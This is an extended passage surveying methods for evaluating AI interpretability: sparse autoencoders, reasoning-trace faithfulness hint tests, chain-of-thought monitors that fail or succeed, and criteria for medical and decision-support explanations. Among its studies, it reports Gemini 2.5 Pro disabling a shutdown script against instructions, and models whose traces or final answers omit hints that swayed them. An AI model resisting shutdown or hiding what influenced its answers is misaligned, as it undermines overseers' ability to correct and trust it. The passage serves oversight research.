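A fluent description can be convincing but wrong, a risk that a list of features doesn't have. The training rewards only accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the text to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods, and an auditor who relies on such descriptions would need to do the same.

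An auditor can also narrow the question by comparing a model before and after a round of training that caused misbehaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI did this. They first selected the autoencoder features whose activity had changed most. This comparison removes everything the two versions have in common, which is most of the noise, but it requires a copy of the earlier model, which a developer will usually have and an outside auditor may not.

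### The turn towards practical tasks

The doubts about sparse autoencoders are part of a wider change in how interpretability researchers judge their work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and turned to problems whose solutions would make advanced AI safer. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tasks on current models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. One example is extracting a hidden objective that a colleague has planted in a model. A proxy task is more demanding than most proxy metrics because somebody has to use the explanation to complete the task.

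The main example is the team's history with autoencoders. For much of 2024, it tried to reduce an autoencoder's error in reconstructing activations from a given number of features. The error fell, but nobody could say how low it had to be for the features to be useful. The team learned more from trying to use the features. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

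The Google DeepMind team concluded that autoencoders are good at finding things nobody thought to look for, but that a researcher with a definite question does better to build a dataset for it. This seems to conflict with Sheshadri and colleagues' results, because autoencoders should then be good at finding an unknown behaviour. The conflict may come from the weak reader or the general prompts. Autoencoders may also find interesting facts about a model more readily than the particular fact an auditor needs.

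The team recommends trying simple methods first, and describes a case where one was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that it would be shut down partway. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when it had been told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning traces, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown did, Gemini always complied.

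Changing the prompt matters more here than reading the trace. A trace that describes confusion might be only a plausible story, but this one led to a correct prediction about what would change the behaviour. That doesn't prove the trace faithful, since a clear instruction might also have stopped a model that had resisted for some other reason, but it did give the developers a way to prevent the behaviour.

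Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had long aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, and that it now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is the worry that investigators will have less to read in reasoning traces. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces are harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have misbehaved in real systems, so there is more to investigate.

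Both teams are reporting their own experience, and neither ran a comparison between practical and ambitious research. Their experience is still worth taking seriously because they had invested heavily in the approach they were scaling back.

### The case for curiosity

One drawback of judging research by tasks is that nobody can write a task for a phenomenon nobody has noticed. The Google DeepMind team gives an example from a project it supervised. Two researchers studying why models make up facts came across features that seemed to track whether a model recognises a person or thing. Strengthening these features could make a model refuse an easy question or invent an answer to one it would normally decline. A project with a fixed target might well have missed these features.

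According to the same document, Lindsey's team in 2025 would take a question such as "What is the Assistant?" and try things for a month or two until something interesting appeared. Lindsey found objective tasks useful for checking final results but not much help along the way, and worried about focusing on them too much. The DeepMind researchers think this approach suited a team that was among the first to look inside each new Claude model, where there was plenty to find. They advise others to limit free exploration to a fixed period and then look for a prediction that could fail. They aim for two weeks themselves, though they say the best length varies.

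A two-week limit would rule out a lot of good science, and a team that drops every line of research that doesn't produce quick results will tend to find only what is easy to find. But both teams want to test their ideas eventually, and they disagree mostly about when. Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, even after changing its priorities.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses recent claims by Goodfire, the interpretability company that made the autoencoders in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark. Goodfire argues that single neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. When it removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If that holds widely, auditors might not need a separate dictionary of features. By DeepMind's standard, though,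 a small rise in error is the same sort of evidence as a good autoencoder score, and someone still has to use the neurons to discover something.

### Testing reasoning traces with hints

Auditors are most likely to read reasoning traces before other explanations because traces need no special tools. To test whether a trace leaves something out, researchers plant an influence and check whether the trace mentions it. Faithfulness metrics for feature attributions, which delete words and record the change in a score, would not show such omissions.

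Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied this test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. It then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as having influenced the answer, and a classifier decided whether the trace acknowledged it. Then

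faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

The five kinds of written hint influenced 10,276 answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size.

Young used two classifiers. One had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. The other accepted any trace with certain keywords, such as "professor", and passed the rest to a panel of three language models.

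| Hint | Influenced answers | Rate by Sonnet 4 | Rate by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata give it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
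| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Young concludes that models are least likely to acknowledge hints that apply social pressure, namely a professor's opinion and the model's own supposed earlier answer, but this result depends on the classifier. Although traces almost always mention the professor, Sonnet 4 classified nearly half of them as showing no sign that the answer relied on the professor's opinion. The professor hint therefore has the highest faithfulness rate of the five hints if a mention is enough, and the second lowest if the trace must admit reliance. Model rankings also depend on the classifier, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B first by keywords (98.9%) and seventh by Sonnet 4 (68.3%).

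Some of the "influenced" answers may have changed for other reasons. A model that is unsure of a hard question may pick a different option the second time and choose the hinted one by chance, in which case there is no influence for the trace to report. A sixth kind of hint, which only moved the wrong option to first place, produced 186 switches, a rough upper limit on how many would have happened anyway. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row happened by chance, and none of their traces mentioned the hint as a reason, the true rate of acknowledging the hint's influence would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. The same correction would raise the rate for the stolen answer key by only about five points.

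Small changes in a hint's wording also seem to affect how often models acknowledge it. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that influenced it, but an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which used less explicit wording, found 39% for the same model. Young suspects that differences in the classifier and model version also contributed to the gap. A single percentage from a hint test is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust a model's traces, though comparing models with the same hints and classifier is more informative.

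Someone who reads only the final answer learns much less than someone who also reads the reasoning trace. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as systematic suppression. A milder explanation is that the models had to choose an option and nobody asked them to list their influences. Either way, a company that shows an auditor only final answers is withholding most of the evidence.

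### Faithful traces and useful traces

An auditor usually wants to catch the answers that a hint has influenced, and a high faithfulness rate doesn't guarantee that she can. The hint test covers only influenced answers, so it doesn't measure how often a trace mentions the hint when the hint had no influence. For example, two models might each answer 1,000 questions with hints and be influenced on 300 of them, while a simple monitor flags every trace that mentions the hint.

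| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Influenced answers whose trace mentions the hint | 90% | 60% |
| Other answers whose trace mentions the hint | 90% | 5% |
| Answers the monitor flags | 900 | 215 |
| Flagged answers that the hint had influenced | 30% | 84% |

If a mention counts as an acknowledgement, model X is much more faithful by the hint test. But its traces don't help this monitor identify influenced answers, because 30% of the flagged answers were influenced, the same share as among all 1,000. Model Y's traces omit 40% of the hints that influenced its answers, but a flag on one of its answers is evidence that the hint influenced it. A better monitor might consider how model X's traces discuss the hint, not just whether they mention it, so the result depends on both the model and the monitor.

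Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers often treat evidence for faithfulness as evidence for monitorability, and vice versa. They call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, which is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's "true reasoning process" and stricter than a match with the model's behaviour. They call a behaviour monitorable by a given kind of monitor if that kind of monitor can detect it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline. They also separate both properties from visibility, which requires only that somebody can see the trace, and from localisability, which requires that changing some small part of the network predictably changes the behaviour.

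### A monitor that failed

Li and colleagues' first study used 200 pieces of code. The main model, DeepSeek-14B, had to decide whether each piece contained a security flaw, what kind of flaw it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it.

One test for faithfulness used probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to detect whether the reasoning trace contained steps such as identifying a flaw. The probes did well, but classifiers that read only the text did about equally well, so the probes may have picked up only the words the model was processing.

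The causal test was more informative. Li and colleagues removed the direction that the probe used to detect that the model had identified a flaw from the model's activations, and the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Removing a random direction changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. The p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Removing the probe's direction also eliminated the step of identifying a flaw from 13 of the 27 traces that had contained it (p = 0.034). This is some evidence that the stated reasoning is connected to the computation behind the answer, but Li and colleagues don't present it as proof that the traces are faithful.

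A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 new cases, the jury agreed with the human grade 42% of the time, while a rule that always answers "correct" would have agreed 53% of the time. The jury also did worse than this rule when grading two larger models. In one case, DeepSeek-14B wrote that null characters inside a piece of text would cause a buffer overflow. All three jurors accepted this, but the functions in question all stop at the first null character, so the overflow could not happen that way.

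The gap between 42% and 53% is only about six cases, and the baseline, a rule that calls every analysis correct, never catches a mistake. The jury caught four of DeepSeek-14B's 16 incorrect analyses, so it was slightly more useful than the rule, despite its lower accuracy. It caught none of the 18 incorrect analyses by the two larger models.

The jurors seem to have lacked the skill to judge the analyses, not just the information. A second human expert who saw exactly what the jury saw agreed moderately well with the first (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the jury's agreement with either expert was about 0.15. An auditor who blamed unfaithful traces might try to make the model write longer ones, and the jury would probably accept those too.

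Li and colleagues expect newer models, such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, to be better monitors. They point out that a monitor more skilled than its human graders would need a different check, such as running the supposed attack to see whether it works.

### A monitor that succeeded

The second study used a hint test with an appeal to authority. DeepSeek-14B correctly answered that a speech by Pope Urban II on Jerusalem concerned pilgrimage. It switched to trade routes when the prompt included a line saying that a Stanford professor preferred that option. The model switched from a right answer to the hinted wrong one on 48 of 398 questions.

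OpenAI's GPT-5.4, acting as a monitor, received the question, the reasoning trace, the model's answer and the correct answer, and had to judge whether the hint had changed the outcome. It was right in all 22 cases, and the hint had changed the outcome in half of them. But the model gave the hinted answer in all of those cases and the correct answer in all the others, so a rule based only on the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22. The result therefore doesn't show that the trace helped the monitor.

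A harder test would include questions on which the model picks the hinted option even without the hint. The rule would wrongly flag those, and a monitor could do better only by using information in the trace. Researchers could also measure the trace's contribution directly by giving the trace to one monitor and withholding it from another.

Li and colleagues also looked for the place in the network where the hint took effect. They copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer returned. Let m be the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the hinted one. Then

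restoration = (m after copying − m with the hint) ÷ (m without the hint − m with the hint)

If the hint lowers m from 2 to −1 and copying raises it back to 0.5, restoration is 1.5 ÷ 3, or one half. A site that carries the hint's influence should show more restoration in the switched cases than in the others. Only one of the seven tests, an initial scan, showed this difference, which disappeared on new cases.

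The monitor's success therefore doesn't show how the hint works inside the model or whether the traces are faithful. About 73% of the traces mentioned the professor, but a mention could be an accurate report or an incidental remark. The failed search doesn't show that the traces are unfaithful either, because the hint's influence may be spread across the network or the methods may be too crude to find it.

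### Stating which links have evidence

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about overseeing a model through its reasoning should attach a "licensing statement" that lists the property claimed, the material examined, and each link in the chain from the model to the monitor. The material matters because a developer's summary of a trace may omit hesitations in the original. Each link is labelled supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if every link it needs is supported, and unlicensed if any needed link is unsupported. If some needed links are only assumed and the rest are supported, the licence is conditional, and the statement should include a way to test each assumption.

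Their example is a university that wants to know whether a tutoring assistant gives in to false claims of authority. The evidence comes from the second study.

| Link | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's computation to the trace | Most traces mention the hint, but nothing connects the mention with the computation | Unsupported |
| From the trace to the answer | None | Assumed |
| From the trace and answer to the monitor's verdict | Right in 22 of 22 cases | Supported |

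The university may therefore use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases. It may assume that the answers are based on the stated reasoning only until someone tests this, for example by editing a trace and seeing whether the answer changes. It may not present the trace to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

A statement like this would reveal when a paper treats written reasoning steps as making a model interpretable. Li and colleagues cite a survey by Barez and colleagues, who found that about a quarter of papers on chain-of-thought reasoning did this. Under the proposed rules, such a paper would have shown only that the reasoning is visible.

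However, the label "unsupported" covers both tests that found evidence against a link and tests that were inconclusive. Li and colleagues searched hard for the connection between computation and trace, but their result was inconclusive, so they had to refuse the licence. If they had never looked, they could have marked the link as assumed and granted a conditional licence. A developer who wanted a favourable statement would therefore have a reason not to test. A separate label for inconclusive results would remove that incentive.

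"Supported" can also mean very little. The monitor in the example needed the correct answer to every question, and a university with those answers could flag wrong ones without the monitor. Because the monitor was tested on only 22 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 85%. The statement would be more useful to the university if it also gave the score of the best rule that ignores the trace.

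## Choosing evaluation criteria from the intended use

The university with the tutoring assistant had good enough evidence to flag swayed answers, but not to tell students how the assistant had reached them. Several groups of researchers want evaluators to start from this kind of distinction, by identifying who needs an explanation and what they are trying to do before deciding what to measure.

### What experts and users say they want

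In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate the importance of 12 criteria for explanations in six usage contexts, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The contexts were improving a model, assessing what it can do, making a decision with its help, adjusting its behaviour, learning about a subject, and auditing.

One group was 35 experts on explanation methods, who each considered one of five applications, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. The other was 32 crowd workers with investing experience, who all considered an investment assistant and skipped the context of improving a model. The table shows the two groups' combined ratings for five criteria in three contexts. Completeness here means covering everything the model uses, or applying to many of its outputs.

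| Criterion | Assessing a model | Making a decision | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Openness about the explanation's own limits | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Showing how certain the model is | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |

Faithfulness had the highest average across all contexts (4.31), which supports the attention researchers give it. But the averages for openness about limits (4.27) and showing certainty (4.20) were nearly as high, and Liao and colleagues knew of no established way to measure the latter.

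The two groups differed most clearly on personalisation, or how well an explanation suits its reader's needs and preferences. Experts rated it 3.14 on average and crowd workers 3.88. When the explanation was meant to help someone adjust a system's behaviour, the ratings were 2.94 and 4.09. For decision-making, experts rated the ability to ask follow-up questions higher than crowd workers did (4.29 against 3.81), although the groups' averages over all contexts were almost identical. Liao and colleagues suggest that users may prefer a system that offers the right explanation unprompted.

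The differences between groups within single contexts are tentative. A test found that the groups valued the criteria differently overall, but it did not find that this difference varied with the context. The groups also judged different applications. All the ratings are opinions, which can be a poor guide to what helps. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, most people preferred the explanation that protected them less well from the AI's mistakes.

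Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings to set weights. A developer would score a method on every criterion, multiply each score by that criterion's weight in the intended context, and add up the results. In an audit, this could give an unfaithful method a high score. If the ratings themselves served as weights, faithfulness would count for only 10.6% of the total, so a completely unfaithful method with perfect scores on the other 11 criteria would get 89% of the maximum score. Requiring a minimum score for faithfulness would prevent this.

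### Study designs from the Dagstuhl seminar

In 2025, 20 researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to design reusable evaluations. Stumpf, Teso and Daly report the results in *Explainability in Focus* (2025). The participants started from Liao and colleagues' list but thought it focused too much on the explanation itself. They added measures of the user, such as whether she understands the model and follows its advice only when it is right.

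They then matched criteria to two contexts. For improving a model, the main measure is how much more the model improves when people correct it with explanations than without them. For auditing, they chose the auditor's actual understanding, the explanations' faithfulness and stability, how many cases the explanations cover, and the auditor's trust in the system. They considered performance and reliance irrelevant to auditing.

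The auditing list is less convincing. An auditor who discovers that a system is unfair should trust it less, so higher trust can't be a general sign of a good explanation. Performance also seems relevant if it means how often auditors find a real fault, which Sheshadri and colleagues measured with planted behaviours.

The seminar's participants also designed three studies in detail but did not carry them out. In the most promising one, a nurse has one free intensive-care bed and several patients who might need it. She chooses a patient by herself, then sees an AI's ranking of the patients by urgency and may change her mind. One group of nurses sees only the ranking. A second group also sees counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the AI to rank another patient higher. A third sees which features led the AI to put one patient above another.

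Each nurse would commit to a choice before seeing the ranking, so Stumpf and colleagues could tell whether the AI changed that choice. The AI would be right in 80% of cases, so a nurse who always followed it would also be right 80% of the time. They would therefore report results separately for the AI's right and wrong recommendations. One group would see recommendations without explanations, a comparison that the anaesthetists' experiment lacked.

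The other two designs need more work. In one, medical experts look at 20 tumour images, about three of which the model has misclassified, and correct its output. The developers then retrain the model on these corrections. Three corrected images will seldom change a neural network measurably, so the study would need many more images or some way to turn each correction into a general rule.

The third design is for judging whether a hiring system is fair. Job applicants, hiring managers and others would look at different displays and answer questionnaires, mostly about how fair and trustworthy the system seems. A display that makes an unfair system look fair could score well. The researchers could instead plant a bias in some versions of the system and count how many participants find it.

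### Four tests for medical devices

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) of the US Food and Drug Administration turn a list of criteria into a procedure for medical devices, consisting of four tests. They illustrate the first three with two kinds of heat map, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM, for a model that detects lesions in mammograms. Half of the 150 mammograms contained a lesion, and because the images were artificial, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was.

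| Test, in order | What it measures | How Lago and colleagues measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | Lowered the X-ray dose or rotated the image, and compared the heat maps |
| Plausibility | Whether the explanation matches what experts would mark | Compared a square around the heat map's hottest area with the lesion's location |
| Fidelity | Whether the explanation reflects how the model works | Randomised the model's weights, or removed the hottest area and ran the model again |
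| Usefulness | Whether doctors work better or faster with the explanation | Not tested in the example |

The heat maps from Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM both varied noticeably with dose and rotation, although the model's accuracy stayed the same. Ablation CAM did better on plausibility and fidelity. Lago and colleagues set no passing thresholds, because they expect each application to need its own.

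One of their examples of high fidelity is doubtful. When they removed the hottest area from a mammogram, the heat map changed a lot but the model's prediction stayed the same. They took the changed heat map as a good sign, but under a deletion test, the unchanged prediction would count against the explanation.

The tests run in this order to save doctors' time, since only explanations that pass the first three go on to a study with people. It is sensible to require consistency, provided the model itself responds steadily to small changes. Requiring plausibility is harder to defend, because it rewards explanations that look right even when the model reached its answer some other way.

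Suppose a model relies on the tumour in 90 of 100 scans and on a label printed in the corner in the other ten. Faithful heat maps would match the doctors' markings in 90 scans, while a program that ignored the model and always outlined the tumour would match them in all 100. If the pass mark were 95, the faithful method would fail at the second stage, and nobody would learn from it that the model sometimes relies on the label. The other program would later fail the fidelity test, but the faithful method would already have been rejected.

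Lago and colleagues recognise the underlying problem, pointing out that a heat map that highlights patient information in the background of an image may correctly show the reasoning of a flawed classifier. They also say that testers should assess plausibility and fidelity independently, but their order of testing doesn't allow this if an implausible method is rejected at the second stage, before its fidelity is tested. It would be safer to test fidelity first, then report plausibility without a pass mark and send the mismatches to the developers.

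Showing explanations to doctors may not protect them from a faulty model's errors. Lago and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which hospital clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Predictions from deliberately biased models made the clinicians less accurate. Adding heat maps, which showed the models relying on irrelevant parts of the X-rays, did not significantly reduce the harm. A developer who saw a series of such heat maps might well have suspected a problem with the model, but a clinician has one patient to diagnose and may not know what a bad heat map looks like.

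Later trials have not repeated this test. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' 2026 experiment did better when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, but they faced its ordinary mistakes, not a planted bias. A device maker who wants to claim that explanations protect doctors from a biased model would need to run the usefulness test with one.

### Scoring against doctors' markings

A plausibility score also depends on details unrelated to the explanation, such as how the doctor marked the image. Overlap is usually measured as the area shared by the heat map and the marking, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a heat map highlights a square 10 pixels wide that exactly encloses a round tumour. The score is 1 if the doctor drew a box around the tumour, about 0.79 if she traced its outline, and 0.01 if she clicked on a single pixel at its centre.

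Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) studied such choices systematically in *Unpacking the Evaluators*. They used two artificial datasets and two medical ones, of brain scans and chest scans. They represented each marked region in four ways: as the region itself, its boundary, a box and a point. They then compared these markings with heat maps from four explanation methods, using metrics for overlap, distance, the location of the hottest point, and the share of the heat map's total value inside the marking.

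They calculated each metric in two ways. A soft score uses all the values in the heat map, while a hard score first turns the heat map into a yes-or-no region, for instance by keeping the top 10% of pixels. For each explanation method, they ranked the four forms of marking by how well the heat maps matched them. Switching from soft to hard scores changed which form came first for one of the four methods on the brain scans and three of the four on the chest scans. The cut-off for hard scores mattered most for the distance metric and hardly at all for the hottest point.

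Karagoz and colleagues conclude that a high score does not establish that an explanation is faithful or useful. They recommend reporting how the results vary with the cut-off and using several kinds of metric. Both recommendations are good advice for anyone who follows Lago and colleagues' procedure, which requires choosing the size of the square drawn around the hottest area.

They also recommend matching the metric to the method, for example by using overlap for methods that highlight compact regions, but this would give each method the test that suits it best. It would make more sense to match the metric to the reader. A doctor deciding where to put a biopsy needle needs the heat map's hottest point to be inside the tumour, while a surgeon deciding how much tissue to remove needs an accurate boundary. The same heat map could be good enough for the doctor and dangerous for the surgeon,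 and averaging several metrics would hide the difference.

### From information to action

Asking readers what they would do with each piece of information is a more direct way to find out what they need. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with an AI's help, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses. Each looked at a static mock interface and described what they would do and what they would expect to happen.

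From the interviews, Mansi and colleagues compiled 12 categories of information and 60 actions. Only two of the categories concern how the model's inputs lead to its outputs, which is what most explanation methods describe. The category participants mentioned most often was outside sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines or state teaching standards. Participants also wanted to know who had built the system, what colleagues had done with its advice, and how to get help. One doctor wanted an answer to a medical question within about 20 minutes.

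The catalogue helps developers write down what an explanation is supposed to achieve. Mansi and colleagues use the example of a system that gives welfare workers a risk score for children. Its developers might expect the score to change workers' minds about which cases to investigate. If the developers find that workers mostly use it to start a conversation with a colleague, they can add information that would help with that conversation. Liao and colleagues' participants rated "actionability" only moderately important, perhaps because nobody had told them which action it meant.

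Most of the actions in the catalogue are mental. Mansi and colleagues counted 2,190 mental actions, such as comparing the output with other knowledge, compared with 200 interactions with the system and 270 actions in the outside world. When asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, one doctor answered, "I think I would trust the application more."

If trusting a system more counts as an action, almost any explanation is actionable, including a misleading one. Mental changes matter, because a doctor who thinks of another treatment may prescribe it. But an evaluation should pair each change with something an observer can check, such as whether the doctor considers more treatments or rejects more wrong recommendations. The interviews can't provide this evidence, because the participants described what they would do with a system that didn't work. The counts also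 depend partly on how finely the researchers divided the actions.

### Validating a metric for one task

Even a well-chosen criterion is expensive to test on people every time a developer changes a method. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a compromise they call task-grounded objective evaluation. Researchers would keep using proxy metrics, but a metric would count as evidence of usefulness only after someone had shown that it predicts how well people do a particular task. On this view, the claim that explanations should be short or stable is a hypothesis that may hold for some tasks but not others.

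A team would name the task, the people who do it and the measure of success. It would then give those people a range of explanations, score the same explanations with the metric, and check whether better scores go with better performance on the task. If they do, the team could use the metric to screen new explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues see this as a cheaper complement to studies with people, not a replacement. They do not say how strong the relationship between scores and performance must be.

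The proposal would rule out much current practice, because most studies that looked for such a relationship found a weak one or none. It resembles the large table that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, but a team can start with the one row it cares about.

Filling even one row takes a lot of work. With 20 explanation methods, the correlation between scores and performance would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant. If fraud analysts reviewed 500 orders with each method, as in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment, at 45 seconds per order, they would need 125 hours, or a full working week for each of the three analysts. Even then, random error in the analysts' results could hide a real relationship. A retailer that updates its explanations every month might find this worthwhile, but one that chooses a method once should just test its two or three candidates with its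 analysts.

Once developers know which metric counts, they will design explanations to score well on it, and these may differ from the explanations in the validation study in just the ways that matter. A team would therefore have to repeat the human test periodically, using some of the explanations the metric ranked highest.

### Simulated users

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) offer another way to save people's time in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. For each kind of explanation, they train a separate program to do the user's task from the material a person would see, including the explanation, and measure its accuracy on new cases. If one program does much better than another, its explanations probably contain more information relevant to the task.

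The task can be quite different from predicting a model's output. In one of Chen and colleagues' three examples, the simulated user has to tell whether a model's training data contained an error, such as missing values filled in with the average. Each case comes from a different dataset and model, so the simulated user can't succeed by memorising one model's faults. Chen and colleagues report that, across the three tasks, large differences between simulated users went with similar differences between people. They intend the method only for choosing which explanations to test on people, and advise researchers to ignore small differences.

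Martin and colleagues tried the method on the fraud experiment, in the simulations described earlier. They call the result initial evidence in favour of simulation, since neither the simulated users nor the analysts did significantly better with explanations. This evidence is weak, because two imprecise measurements can easily both show no significant difference even if they are unrelated. On average, the simulated users also did better with TreeInterpreter and SHAP than with the score alone, but the analysts did worse.

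The simulated users did not closely match the analysts on individual orders. Martin and colleagues took pairs of orders, one that an analyst had judged fraudulent and one that she had not. The simulated user gave the first a higher risk in 68% to 73% of pairs, depending on the explanation. The fraud model's own score did equally well (70% to 73%), so training a simulated user did not improve predictions of the analysts' decisions.

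Tests with simulated users can also overestimate or underestimate how much an explanation helps people. If the signs of the toy model's Shapley values were reversed, every feature would appear to lower the score. This would mislead a person, but a program trained on labelled examples would soon learn that a minus sign means a rise, and would do as well as with the correct values. An explanation that saves an analyst from scrolling through 112 features may help her a great deal but do nothing for a program that reads all of them at once. Simulation is therefore most useful for finding explanations that lack the necessary information altogether, when the reader has no other way to get it.

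### Who chooses the task and what carries over

Each of these proposals starts from a task that the developer or researcher usually chooses. A company that buys a hiring system might evaluate explanations by how quickly managers can review applications. A rejected applicant would want to know whether she could contest the decision, and an explanation that helps the managers might not help her. Stumpf and colleagues observe that audits usually leave out the people a system has harmed, who may not know about the harm or have a way to challenge it. Mansi and colleagues interviewed doctors and teachers, but not the patients and students whom their decisions affect.

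In credit, the law partly settles whose task the evaluation should use, because it gives refused applicants a right to reasons. In other fields, developers should at least state whose task they chose. The scorecard that Lago and colleagues propose for medical devices has a section for stating the intended reader, task and model, so a hospital can check whether the evaluation matches its own use. A regulator or patients' group could also name tasks that the manufacturer has to include.

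Little is known about how far a result carries over to a new setting. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, the heat maps that helped people predict the husky classifier's outputs did not help them predict the fox classifier's. The two fraud experiments gave conflicting results even with the same three analysts, so a metric validated in the first might have failed in the second.

Liao and colleagues found no significant difference between experts' ratings for the five applications. This might suggest that criteria carry over between applications more easily than measurements do, but only about seven experts considered each application, too few to detect anything but large differences. The properties they wanted might also work differently in a hiring system than in a hospital. The only direct way to check whether a metric carries over is to validate it on some tasks and test whether it predicts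 people's performance on others.

If every team used its own task and metric, researchers could not compare methods across papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject a single universal benchmark but want results to accumulate, and these aims are in tension. A team could also pick a task on which its method does well, just as it can now pick a faithfulness metric that favors its method.

General tests, such as randomising a model's weights, would still be useful for catching broken methods. To compare how useful explanations are, researchers could share a few well-defined tasks instead of one benchmark. The intensive-care design would be a reasonable first choice if whoever runs it publishes the cases, the explanations and the nurses' decisions, so that others can check new metrics against the same results.

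## Measuring an explanation by the decisions it improves

Suppose explanations raise the nurses' accuracy by two percentage points in the intensive-care study. That result alone doesn't show whether an explanation could have helped much more. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, ICML 2026) offers a way to find out, using statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. It defines an explanation's value as the improvement it brings to a specified decision, and compares that with the most that any decision-maker could have gained.

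### The biopsy decision

One of their examples is a doctor who has to decide whether to order a biopsy. The state is whether the patient has the disease, which the doctor doesn't know when she decides. Her possible actions are to order the biopsy or not, and a utility function scores each combination of action and state. Anything she sees before deciding is a signal, including the patient's scan, a model's prediction and any explanation of that prediction. The evaluator also has to know how often each signal occurs with each state, usually from past cases with known outcomes.

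In an invented example, 30% of patients have a disease. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if she is not, and skipping it scores 0.5 either way. A biopsy is therefore the better choice only when the chance of disease is above 50%.

To find the highest possible score, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal Bayesian agent. It knows how signals and states go together, updates its beliefs correctly, and always takes the action with the highest expected score. If V stands for the signals the agent sees, then

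R(V) = average over V of the highest expected score that any action offers, given V

Nobody who sees only V can do better than R(V) on average. An agent with no signals knows only that 30% of patients are ill. It would score 0.30 by ordering biopsies for everyone and 0.50 by ordering none, so it orders none. Suppose a perfect reading of the scan reveals exactly who is ill. The agent then orders biopsies only for those patients and scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

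Guo and colleagues call the difference, 0.15, the theoretic value of explanation. It measures the value of having information about individual patients when making this decision. The name is a little confusing because the calculation doesn't involve an explanation. Hullman stresses in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that this ceiling depends on the task, not the explanation method. If it is low, the evaluator should look for a different task before testing explanations.

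An evaluator can also calculate how much of the 0.15 gain an explanation provides by itself. Suppose a heatmap flags 40% of patients, and 60% of those flagged are ill, compared with 10% of the rest. An agent that sees only the flags orders biopsies for the flagged patients and scores 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54. The heatmap alone provides 0.04 of the possible gain. An agent can achieve the other 0.11 only by also using information from the scan.

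### Why an ideal agent learns nothing from an explanation

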